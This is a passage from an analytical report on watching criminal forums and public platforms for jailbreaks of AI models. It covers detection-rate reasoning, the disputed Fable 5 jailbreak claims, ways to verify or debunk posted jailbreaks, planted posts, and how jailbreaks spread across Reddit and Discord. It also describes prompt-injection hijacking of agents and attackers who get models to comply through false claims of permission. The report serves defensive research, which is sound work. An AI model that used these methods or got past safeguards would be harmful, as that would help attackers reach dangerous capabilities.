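That conclusion is fairly safe for public jailbreaks. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as "publicly known" if someone could readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Journalists, rival researchers and bounty hunters run the same searches as the hired firms, and many of them would want to announce it if they found a working universal jailbreak, so at least one of them would probably find it before long. Anthropic's knowledge of private groups depends much more on whether an analyst has managed to get in.

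In 2025, Anthropic hoped to notice jailbreaks that people were already using partly through offline monitoring, the slower check on conversations after they have happened. By February 2026, it had "de-emphasized" this monitoring because the results weren't actionable enough. If the hired firms miss a private jailbreak, Anthropic is now less likely to notice it in its own traffic.

### How much does finding nothing prove?

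The answer depends on how likely the monitoring was to find a jailbreak if there was one. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 30% chance that a working universal jailbreak for a company's model is circulating in private. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 300 would have such a jailbreak in circulation and 700 wouldn't.

If monitoring catches one in five, it finds 60 of the 300 jailbreaks and misses 240. The 700 companies with nothing to find also get a clean result, assuming their analysts test what they collect and don't mistake a jailbreak that fails for one that works. Of the 940 companies with a clean result, 240, or about 26%, have a jailbreak circulating anyway, which is only slightly below the original 30%. If monitoring catches nine in ten, it misses only 30, and about 4% of the 730 companies with a clean result have a jailbreak circulating.

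With *b* for the chance before looking and *d* for the detection rate, as in the earlier form of Bayes' rule:

chance that a jailbreak is circulating after a clean result = *b* × (1 − *d*) / (*b* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*))

| Chance before looking | Monitoring catches 20% | Monitoring catches 50% | Monitoring catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

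These numbers are illustrative. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell which column applies. Based on its two findings, I would put public jailbreaks towards the right of the table and private ones towards the left.

Searching for longer helps only if each month brings a new chance of success. If monitoring had a new 20% chance every month of catching a jailbreak that was circulating all along, nine months of finding nothing would lower the chance that one was circulating from 30% to about 5%. But a firm that can't get into a closed group in June probably can't get into it in July either. Suppose half of all private jailbreaks circulate in groups that no hired analyst can enter. If perfect monitoring of every other group found nothing, there would still be an 18% chance that one was circulating, however long the monitoring lasted.

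A company could measure its detection rate by planting harmless fake API keys in closed forums and counting how many its hired firms report. It could also check whether the firms noticed leaks it had learned about elsewhere. Decoys are an established security technique, and plans Anthropic published in 2024 included fake model weights to catch intruders. Anthropic hasn't said whether it tests its forum monitoring this way.

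In June 2026, ZeroFox reported Telegram offers of jailbreaks for older Claude models, but these offers don't show whether Anthropic's finding about weapons is right. Even if some of the jailbreaks were real, they may have worked only for fraud or malware.

### What the August 2026 report added

Anthropic released its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. His review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mention no new discovery from forums or black markets, but they describe events that make February's clean result less reassuring.

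Mowshowitz gathers from the report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and he doubts that even the institute is near the limit. This suggests that there are more jailbreaks to find than the bounty revealed, which is a reason to start from a lower row of the table. It doesn't show that the hired firms are bad at their job, because inventing a jailbreak and spotting someone else's are different skills.

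Anthropic has also had trouble with a leaked key, much as it had feared. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the safeguards that block biological questions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The case supports looking for leaked keys, but watching markets for them can miss people who want a key for their own use, because they have no need to advertise it.

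The largest failure came from a setting, not a jailbreak or a stolen key. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting switched off the guards for all traffic from the platforms where Anthropic's contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the record of what the guards would have flagged. When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the stored conversations. Staff then read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

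This gap was open throughout the period covered by February's clean result. Searching forums for jailbreaks was unlikely to reveal it, because the contractors didn't need a jailbreak. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company also thinks the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

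Anthropic also relies on an absence of evidence elsewhere in the August report, in an argument about prompt injection that ai.rud.is describes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and someone might use this to hijack an agent that is exempt from the guards. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give real help with a biological weapon, partly because anyone who could hijack agents reliably could already make money by using them for ordinary work at the victim's expense, and no large operation of that sort seems to have succeeded. The incentive is real, so the argument carries some weight, but how much depends on how well Anthropic can see the places where such an operation would sell its services.

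More people now have reason to look for jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic expected limited demand because its guards covered few subjects and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. Fable 5, released in June 2026, has much broader guards. Anthropic expected them to block many hacking tasks that security professionals do routinely, at least until it could better identify trustworthy users. Fable 5 also shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, so a jailbreak for Fable 5 could be very valuable. A clean result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about late 2026.

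Newer evidence comes from inside the company. In September, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It had found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic can see its own traffic far better than a closed forum, so this clean result probably deserves more weight than the one from private spaces, though the company may still have missed attackers who hid what they were doing.

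### What other companies disclose

Most of what AI companies publish about outside sources is in case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes one about a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to build ransomware and sold it to others. This case shows that investigators follow the criminal trade, but the sale came after the abuse, so it gave no early warning.

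Google's disclosures come closest to Anthropic's. Its Threat Intelligence Group, which includes the security firm Mandiant, publishes the AI Threat Tracker. In the November 2025 edition, the group described advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums and judged that the market for these tools had matured that year. In February 2026, it reported that a toolkit advertised as a custom-built criminal AI ran on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. ThreatDown later found that Kriminal similarly ran on Grok.

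Google reports what criminals are selling and how hackers, including state-backed ones, use Gemini. In these two editions, it doesn't give a list of monitoring targets like Anthropic's or report whether anyone looked for a universal jailbreak for Gemini and failed to find one.

Microsoft's best-known disclosure is its lawsuit against the network that resold stolen access to its AI services. The lawsuit doesn't describe routine monitoring or show how often Microsoft looks and finds nothing.

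OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use mainly describe groups whose accounts it has banned and what they did with its models. They include much less about what it watches outside its products. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has paid for universal jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first one that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. It hasn't published an account of comparing that reward with black-market prices to see whether it was high enough.

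Meta and xAI have published no comparable account of watching forums for jailbreaks of their models. Meta's threat reports have dealt mainly with covert influence campaigns on its social networks. It has also released many of its models for download, and anyone with a private copy can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. xAI's omission is more striking because outside researchers have repeatedly found criminal services running on Grok. xAI may be watching such services without announcing it, and any company has a reason not to reveal where its analysts are, because the people they watch can read its reports.

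## How can analysts tell a working attack from a boast or a scam?

Someone who posts a jailbreak may be lying, mistaken, or selling a method that the model's developer blocked months ago. Analysts usually start with the checks that take the least effort and save the harder ones for claims that pass. They look at who posted the claim, whether the method is new, and whether anyone else has got it to work. Then they try the method on the model named in the post and check whether the answers would help an attacker.

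### From the poster's record to the model's answers

A seller's long record on a forum is some evidence that an offer is real, because a seller who cheats customers would lose the reputation that attracts them. Sophos describes one forum member who had written more than 400 posts in over four years and received more than 600 positive reactions. Another had good feedback but had also faced complaints in the forum's dispute section. Praise in the replies is much weaker evidence. Sophos saw two newcomers offer cheap access to AI models, and other members quickly endorsed both. The endorsers could have been satisfied customers, friends or the sellers themselves under other names.

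Analysts compare a method with a catalogue of known jailbreaks to see whether it is new. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, tests every new model against its whole catalogue. It found that 130 old jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it lost access to Fable 5 within days and expects the last figure to rise. An old jailbreak has therefore probably stopped working on a new model, but someone still has to test it. With a catalogue, software can rerun every known method without an analyst reading each post.

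Independent reports can be hard to count because many people may be repeating one claim. A report is independent if its author ran the method and shows their own results. In late June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that people had bypassed the model's restrictions. Bruce Schneier is a respected security expert, but the post included no test of its own, so an analyst should count it as a repetition.

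Testers next try to reproduce the attack under controlled conditions. They use the exact model and version named in the post, with the same safeguards that customers face. They ask a fixed set of harmful questions with the jailbreak and again without it. If the model gives the same answers both times, the jailbreak adds nothing.

Testers also have to repeat each attempt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in 20 tries on average, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and a tester needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker with a simple script can easily make 59 tries, so a tester who stops after ten may dismiss a real threat.

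Finally, someone has to judge the answers, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give wrong, vague or widely available information. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Claude models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. One program scored the answers during each attack, and five AI models from different companies then judged every apparent success. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five found the answer harmful. For Fable 5, the panel rejected between 40% and 70% of the apparent successes, depending on the type of attack.

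Any single success rate depends partly on the judge. Across all three Claude models, the strictest judge rated 20% of the apparent successes as harmful, while the most lenient rated 66.5% as harmful.

Judging an answer by its opening is also risky. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks on Fable 5.1, a later version, and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational note, then gave the harmful information anyway. Someone checking screenshots of the first few lines would have marked these as failed attacks.

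### Two grades for every claim

Intelligence analysts grade a source and its information separately. In the Admiralty code, which NATO uses, they grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). They use F for the source or 6 for the information when they have no basis for a judgement. Most claims from new forum accounts start at F6.

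Separate grades stop analysts from accepting a weak claim because they trust the person making it, or ignoring a strong one because they don't. A seller with years of good reviews might get a B for reliability, but if the seller says a new jailbreak works on every model and offers no evidence, the claim is still a 6. If a stranger posts the full text of a jailbreak and testers get it to work, the claim rises to 1, but the stranger remains an F.

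An AI company can try a posted jailbreak on its own model within the hour, whereas most users of intelligence can't directly test what they hear, such as a report that an army is about to move. When the company can run a test, the source's grade matters mainly for deciding what to test first. The grade matters more when there is nothing to test, for example when a seller claims to have a private jailbreak and 20 customers for it.

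### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-speaking member of a criminal forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The poster said this removed the restrictions on computer security topics, and attached a demonstration, the complete jailbreak and an explanation. ZeroFox reported the post on 16 June but did not say whether anyone had tested the method. It also reported that a member of another forum had been asking whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models, which suggests that criminals were also unsure whether jailbreaks worked on them.

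ZeroFox rated its findings "medium" in importance and warned that it can't always verify its information. The report uses "almost certain" only for general judgements, such as its prediction that criminals will keep looking for weaknesses in these models. A hurried reader could easily think the phrase also applies to the forum post.

Part of the poster's claim may have been true but unimportant. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat extracting one as a security risk. Rewriting or evading those instructions wouldn't switch off the classifier guards. Nobody has publicly answered the more important question of whether the attached jailbreak got past those guards.

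In a better-known claim on X that week, a prominent jailbreaker said they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

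The jailbreaker could have been honestly mistaken about which model answered. Fable 5 routes requests on sensitive subjects to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a person can question one model and get an answer from the other. A controlled reproduction therefore has to record which model replied.

The two sides also meant different things by "jailbreak". Anthropic counted only methods that got past its core safeguards and gave real help with something such as a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It conceded that people can coax nearly any language model into continuing after it has refused. Under this report's broader definition, that can be a jailbreak even if the answer is harmless. The screenshots may therefore have shown a jailbreak of the model's own refusals, but they didn't show that anyone had got past the core safeguards.

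The claim with the largest consequences came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

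Officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. In the Admiralty code, that would justify grading Amazon A or B for reliability, but it is much weaker evidence that the finding was dangerous. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

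Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the restriction, reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, reached a similar view. She found that the researchers had used ordinary defensive requests and then needed manual work to turn the results into test scripts, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune.

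Both accounts come from Anthropic or a reviewer it chose, and Amazon won't discuss what it told the government. Still, the comparison with weaker models is strong evidence because outsiders can repeat it. Amazon appears to have demonstrated a real but narrow gap in the safeguards, which gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. What the other five companies told officials remains unknown.

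None of these sources links the underground chatter to the restriction of 12 June, though ZeroFox's report mentions the restriction. Anthropic and Axios both trace it to Amazon's report. Hall instead attributes it to the viral X post, which was public rather than underground, but offers no evidence beyond the timing. Amazon's reason for testing the model is also unclear. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) couldn't establish whether the White House had asked for the test, though Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

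Specialists had already shown that the safeguards could fail. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. The two statements are compatible if the institute's jailbreak worked only on some kinds of request.

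Franco's later tests suggest that Fable 5 was hard to break but far from immune. Two types of automated attack, each run on all 7,826 requests, succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity, the subject of both the forum post and Amazon's report, only four of about 1,400 attempts on Fable 5 succeeded, and none of those produced an exploit. Fable 5's success rate was low partly because the model answered just 56% of the attempts. When it did answer, the more persistent of the two attacks worked about as often as on Opus 4.8.

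These results make a sweeping claim to have defeated Fable 5's hacking restrictions less likely to be true. They don't rule out the forum member's jailbreak, because Franco used other methods. To find out whether that jailbreak worked, someone would have to run the attached text on Fable 5 as it was on 10 June, before Anthropic retrained its guards.

### What attackers actually do with models

Forum posts are evidence of what people say. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined what people did with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study selected accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches.

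Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds (560 accounts) used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had the highest average risk scores of any group. The share of all accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The risk score measures how worrying an account's behaviour was, not whether its attacks worked.

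Dupont and colleagues read forum conversations from the first half of 2025 and found criminals mostly at the stage of curiosity. During some of those months, Anthropic was already catching people who used Claude to build malware. Forum talk can therefore understate what attackers are doing as well as exaggerate it. Sophos suspects that some criminals are experimenting quietly.

Analysts also have a reason not to rank threats by how expert a poster sounds. In the study, technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of an account's risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned for hacking, so analysts can't use it to estimate how common hacking is among Claude's users or how much fraud they commit.

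A second set of evidence comes from attackers' own machines. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log what users ask, and some hackers accidentally left their logs exposed online, as a researcher explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected these logs and published its analysis in August 2026.

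Talos found none of the elaborate jailbreaks common in forum discussions. Most attackers simply told the model that they had permission, and it usually complied. Models sometimes kept refusing, as when one wouldn't run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. After repeated refusals, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which carried out the requests.

Someone who can get what they want with a one-line false claim of permission doesn't need to buy a jailbreak or ask for help, so forum monitors may have no post to find. This applies best to hacking, where attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. A false claim is unlikely to work as well on a subject such as nerve agents, which Anthropic's guards cover and few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about. The logs do support the forum evidence on one point, because some attackers appeared to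 be using stolen company accounts and API keys.

The logs also show that an attack can fail even when the model cooperates. In one operation, the model built and ran a password-guessing tool, but about 1.9 million guesses produced no login. In another, a model took more than 4,200 actions for one user and found real recordings from private cameras, but failed to take over a server. A French-speaking attacker did better, assembling a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collecting information from 54 of them. Talos concluded that the user's skill largely determined the result.

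Talos's evidence consists of case studies, so analysts can't use it to estimate how often models refuse or attacks succeed. It also over-represents careless people, since careful attackers don't leave their logs in public. In some cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user was a criminal or a security tester working for a client.

Some forum members also doubt claims about AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and combine software vulnerabilities at an expert level. Sophos saw some established members question this claim, although many others speculated about how they might use such a model. Still others dismissed AI altogether and advised people to rely on their own skills. Sophos gives examples rather than a count, so the number of sceptics is unknown.

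When a doubtful buyer asks a seller for proof, the seller's response is often more informative to an analyst than the advertisement. Complaints from people who have paid are even better evidence, though rivals can fake them as easily as sellers can fake reviews.

### False and planted posts

A false post takes little effort to write but can take up hours of a defender's time. Most people who write them only want money or attention, but someone could also post them to keep analysts busy while a real jailbreak circulates, or to learn how quickly the company reacts. Language models make this easier, since one person can use them to produce hundreds of different posts in an afternoon.

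Bug bounty programmes already face a version of this problem. Talos found inexperienced people using AI to look for flaws and write reports, sometimes without understanding the findings well enough to answer questions about them. It expects the programmes to receive large numbers of these low-value reports. The people submitting them want a reward and probably mean no harm, but reading their reports still wastes staff time.

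Suppose someone plants 200 fake jailbreaks, and each takes three hours to check fully by hand. Checking them all would take one analyst 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Software can first run each one on a set of test questions overnight. If it discards 95% as failures, the analyst has only ten left to check, which takes 30 hours. Posts that contain no method can wait until the seller shows something testable.

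This protection is weaker against a fake that produces alarming but useless answers, because those answers would pass a simple automatic test. Many of the apparent successes in Franco's study passed such a test before the panel rejected them. Using a panel of judges helps, as does asking a weaker model the same question. If the weaker model gives the same information, the finding isn't urgent. Anthropic's draft severity scale likewise stops scoring a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new.

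Analysts can save time by ranking posts by the poster's record, but they shouldn't rely on it too heavily. If they always ignore new accounts, an attacker can share a real jailbreak from a new account and expect nobody to test it. Testing a random sample of low-ranked posts would make this tactic riskier for attackers and let analysts estimate how many real jailbreaks the ranking misses.

A company can also harm itself more by reacting to a claim than by ignoring it. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. If a planted post provoked a similar change, it would disrupt ordinary customers' work without hindering any attacker. A company can prevent most of this harm by requiring someone to reproduce a jailbreak before it changes its safeguards, because a fake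 one won't work when tested.

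## How much earlier do forums show an attack?

A company needs time to test a jailbreak and then change its safeguards. Forum monitoring provides that time only if somebody posts early enough. With Tay, the warning came hours before the attack. Nobody outside the AI companies can reliably calculate the lead time for jailbreaks shared today, because one of the necessary dates is in the companies' private logs.

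### Four dates

Every attack of this kind has four dates: when someone discovers the method, when someone first posts about it where an outsider could read it, when many people are using it, and when the company detects it in its own traffic. Lead time is the time between the first post and wide use. The value of a warning also depends on when the company would have noticed the attack without it.

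Suppose someone discovers a jailbreak on 1 March and posts it on a chat server on 11 March. The company's offline monitoring detects it on 21 March, and by 25 March hundreds of accounts are using it. The lead time from the post to wide use is 14 days, but an analyst who read the post immediately would have gained only ten, because the company would have known by 21 March anyway. If the analyst takes three days to find the post and testers take two more to confirm that the jailbreak works, the gain shrinks to five days. The guard team then has nine days to retrain the classifier before the jailbreak is in wide use.

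The lead time depends on the threshold chosen for "wide use", such as 100 accounts in a day. Only the company can count those accounts, so outside researchers measure up to an event they can see, such as the method's appearance on another website or its first mention in a security firm's report. Either event could come weeks before or after wide use began.

A post comes before an attack when its author wants credit or help, since the readers are the people who will carry it out. The instructions for abusing Tay are an example. Other posts appear while an attack is under way, such as when a seller who already has customers advertises for more, or when users ask for a replacement because their usual jailbreak has stopped working. People also give away methods they no longer need. The free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023 that Stevens found still on offer is probably an example.

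An engineer often can't tell from a post's text which of these it is, but can tell from the company's logs. If the engineer searches the logs for the jailbreak's most distinctive phrase and finds it in entries from six weeks before the post, the warning came too late to prevent the attack, though it may still help the company find accounts it had missed.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete record of where and when jailbreaks appeared, but it is now three years old. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit boards, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. As a check, three people separately labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed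 with one another almost perfectly.

To follow a jailbreak from place to place, the researchers had to recognise it after people had edited it. They scored every pair of jailbreaks by how few single-character changes would turn one into the other, and linked the pairs whose similarity was above 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 clusters of prompts with many links among them. Shen and colleagues call these clusters "communities", but they are groups of similar texts. Readers could easily mistake them for groups of people, especially in later summaries such as *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), which mentions 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

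About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two of the 14 sources and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest appeared in seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues found only a slight difference in effectiveness between the two groups, though they suggest that jailbreaks spread because they work. Prompts from the large families got answers to 68.5% of forbidden questions from GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the small families. Sixteen prompts in that sample succeeded more than 95% of the time. A company that waits for a jailbreak to become popular before testing it will lose time and miss some of the strongest ones.

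Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord. The earliest of the large jailbreak families first appeared on one Reddit board on 8 January 2023, and its variants reached other boards and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

Someone watching Reddit and Discord would therefore have seen jailbreak prompts about three weeks before someone watching only the websites. The lead time before an attack became widespread is unknown, because the researchers recorded when texts appeared, not how many people used them. If most users got their jailbreaks from the websites, the lead time could have been 23 days or more. If Reddit's own readers were enough to make the attack widespread, it could have been only hours, since anyone there could have copied a prompt the day it was posted.

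The route by which jailbreaks spread also changed before the study ended. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks, and several newer families appeared there first. By that autumn, a company that had focused its monitoring on Reddit and Discord in the spring would have been finding many jailbreaks late.

One family took much longer to spread. Shen and colleagues named it "Anarchy" because its prompts tended to draw unethical answers. It began on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. It may have been slow because members had asked one another on Discord not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Someone who read only Reddit would have discovered the family just 17 days before its last prompt, which dates from 9 September.

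This case is a good argument for joining closed groups, though this one was barely closed. The researchers found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results. The members' request kept the prompts off Reddit for months, but anyone who followed an invitation link could see them. A group that vets its members could presumably keep a jailbreak secret for longer, but data from publicly listed servers can't show how much longer. The delay of nearly five months is also a reason to be cautious about what we conclude from Anthropic's failure to find a universal jailbreak in private spaces.

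Early notice of jailbreaks didn't lead to a quick fix in 2023. Shen and colleagues ran 55 prompts from the large families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Nine of the 11 families had appeared by early April, so people had been posting these jailbreaks for months before a version of the model resisted them. OpenAI may have acted against individual accounts in the meantime, which a test of the model wouldn't show. Still, fixing the model seems to have caused the long delay, rather than finding the posts. The November fix was also easy to weaken, since rewording the prompts raised the best one's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

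Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 did so for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most prolific refined 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Persistent accounts like these may be worth watching because they are likely to be among the first to post a working jailbreak when a company releases a model.

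### What PrompTrend measured

*PrompTrend* tried to make this sort of collection continuous. Its software was designed to check Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and specialist security forums every hour, and the study covers January to May 2025. The software searched posts for 127 terms associated with attacks, then used a language model to judge whether the remaining posts were relevant. After it merged near-duplicates, 198 jailbreaks and similar prompts remained, none of them from X.

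The researchers altered the prompts in 71 ways, including translation and emotional appeals, and tested them on five Claude models and four OpenAI models. About 2.0% of the attempts succeeded.

| Where the prompt was first found | Prompts | Success on all nine models | On Claude models | On OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (42.9%) | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 (31.3%) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
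| GitHub | 36 (18.2%) | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 (7.6%) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Prompts from Discord worked best on Claude, and those from GitHub worked slightly better on OpenAI's models. According to the study, this is because live chat suits people refining emotional appeals and role-play, to which the Claude models were more susceptible, while GitHub's users favour technical tricks. Individual models ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both long superseded. The study recommends that companies using Claude watch Discord first, though it rates the differences between platforms as small.

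The study's numbers are too unreliable to support much more than that. It reports that 2,800 distinct vulnerabilities qualified for assessment, but its software produced only 352 candidates for analysis, of which 312 were readable. It also reports 199,368 tests and attributes the excess over the planned number to retries. That total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, which suggests that the researchers also tested the near-duplicates, so a prompt with many copies would have counted many times. The study gives an average success rate of 1.3% on OpenAI's models, which is lower than each of the four platform figures that should make up that average.

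The study also reports success rates of 11% and 17% for prompts it had scored as low and moderate risk. These rates come from 22,152 tests (312 × 71), so the researchers probably counted an altered prompt as a success if any of the nine models complied. That would explain why the rates are higher than the 2.0%. The tests used altered prompts, so none of these rates shows how well the original posts would have worked.

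The study's main weakness on lead time is that the researchers took a single snapshot. Their design includes new tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and a way to follow jailbreaks between platforms, but they left both for later. Their diagram of a jailbreak spreading from forums to GitHub, Discord and Reddit is a hypothetical example. They write that communities share attacks "often weeks or months before" formal security assessments include them, but they cite earlier work for this and don't measure it.

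Only 16.9% of the alterations had meaningful success on more than one family of models. A jailbreak's lead time against one company's model may therefore not predict its lead time against another's, because someone has to adapt the jailbreak first.

### What 2026 has added

Newer studies offer better evidence on where and why people post than on how early forums show an attack. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that talk of jailbreaking and content policy on ChatGPT's largest Reddit board often peaked in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5. Launches seem to prompt such posts. A forum member claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 one day after its release, and ZeroFox reports that another forum user said cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots. If thousands of people start trying to jailbreak a model on the same day, there may be very little time between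 the first post about a method and its wide use.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found copy-and-paste jailbreaks increasingly ineffective. It describes the misuse of project files, which change how a coding agent behaves, as a more significant development. Stevens similarly describes people moving from fixed prompts to repeatable procedures. If both sources are right, the date when a particular text first appears will matter less, because attackers will share a file or program and adapt it to each target. Analysts would then need to record when someone released the tool and when others began to report success with it.

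Neither Check Point Research nor Stevens gives the time between first post and wide use, and IT Brew's account of the Open Measures research gives no timings. *Blind Compliance* (2026) says jailbreaks circulate freely in their own communities but are "not well-studied outside these communities". The 23-day average from 2023 is still the most useful public figure, though most of the sites, prompts and models behind it have changed.

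### The longer record in computer security

Researchers have spent much longer studying whether online talk predicts attacks on ordinary software. Their task is slightly different because the flaws are usually already public, each with a number in a catalogue called CVE, and researchers try to predict which ones attackers will exploit.

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, collected tweets containing "CVE" from February 2014 to January 2015. The tweets named 5,865 flaws disclosed during that year. The researchers took their evidence of real attacks from the antivirus company Symantec, whose detection signatures covered 77 of the flaws (1.3%).

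They judged their detector by its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases it catches, called the detection rate in the earlier examples). The standard severity score for software flaws never reached a precision of 9% at any threshold, which means it gave more than ten false alarms for each correct one. A classifier that also used the tweets could reach roughly ten times that precision on Microsoft and Adobe products, for which Symantec had good records. But raising precision lowered recall, so a team that wanted fewer false alarms would miss more of the exploited flaws.

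Tweets rarely gave notice of a flaw before its official disclosure. Researchers found 47 apparent cases. Of these, 11 were typing errors, 13 involved disagreement about the disclosure date, five were open-source developers discussing a fix, and five had no clear explanation. The other 13 were leaks by people who had confidential knowledge of the flaw. After disclosure, defenders could have very little time. Security researchers detected attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, 21 hours after it became public.

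Predictions of this kind also become less accurate over time. In Dumitraș (2015), the team repeated an older experiment on predicting demonstration exploits, which prove that a flaw is usable, but couldn't reproduce its performance. Since 2007, such exploits had become scattered across blogs and mailing lists, and attackers were using a smaller share of the known flaws.

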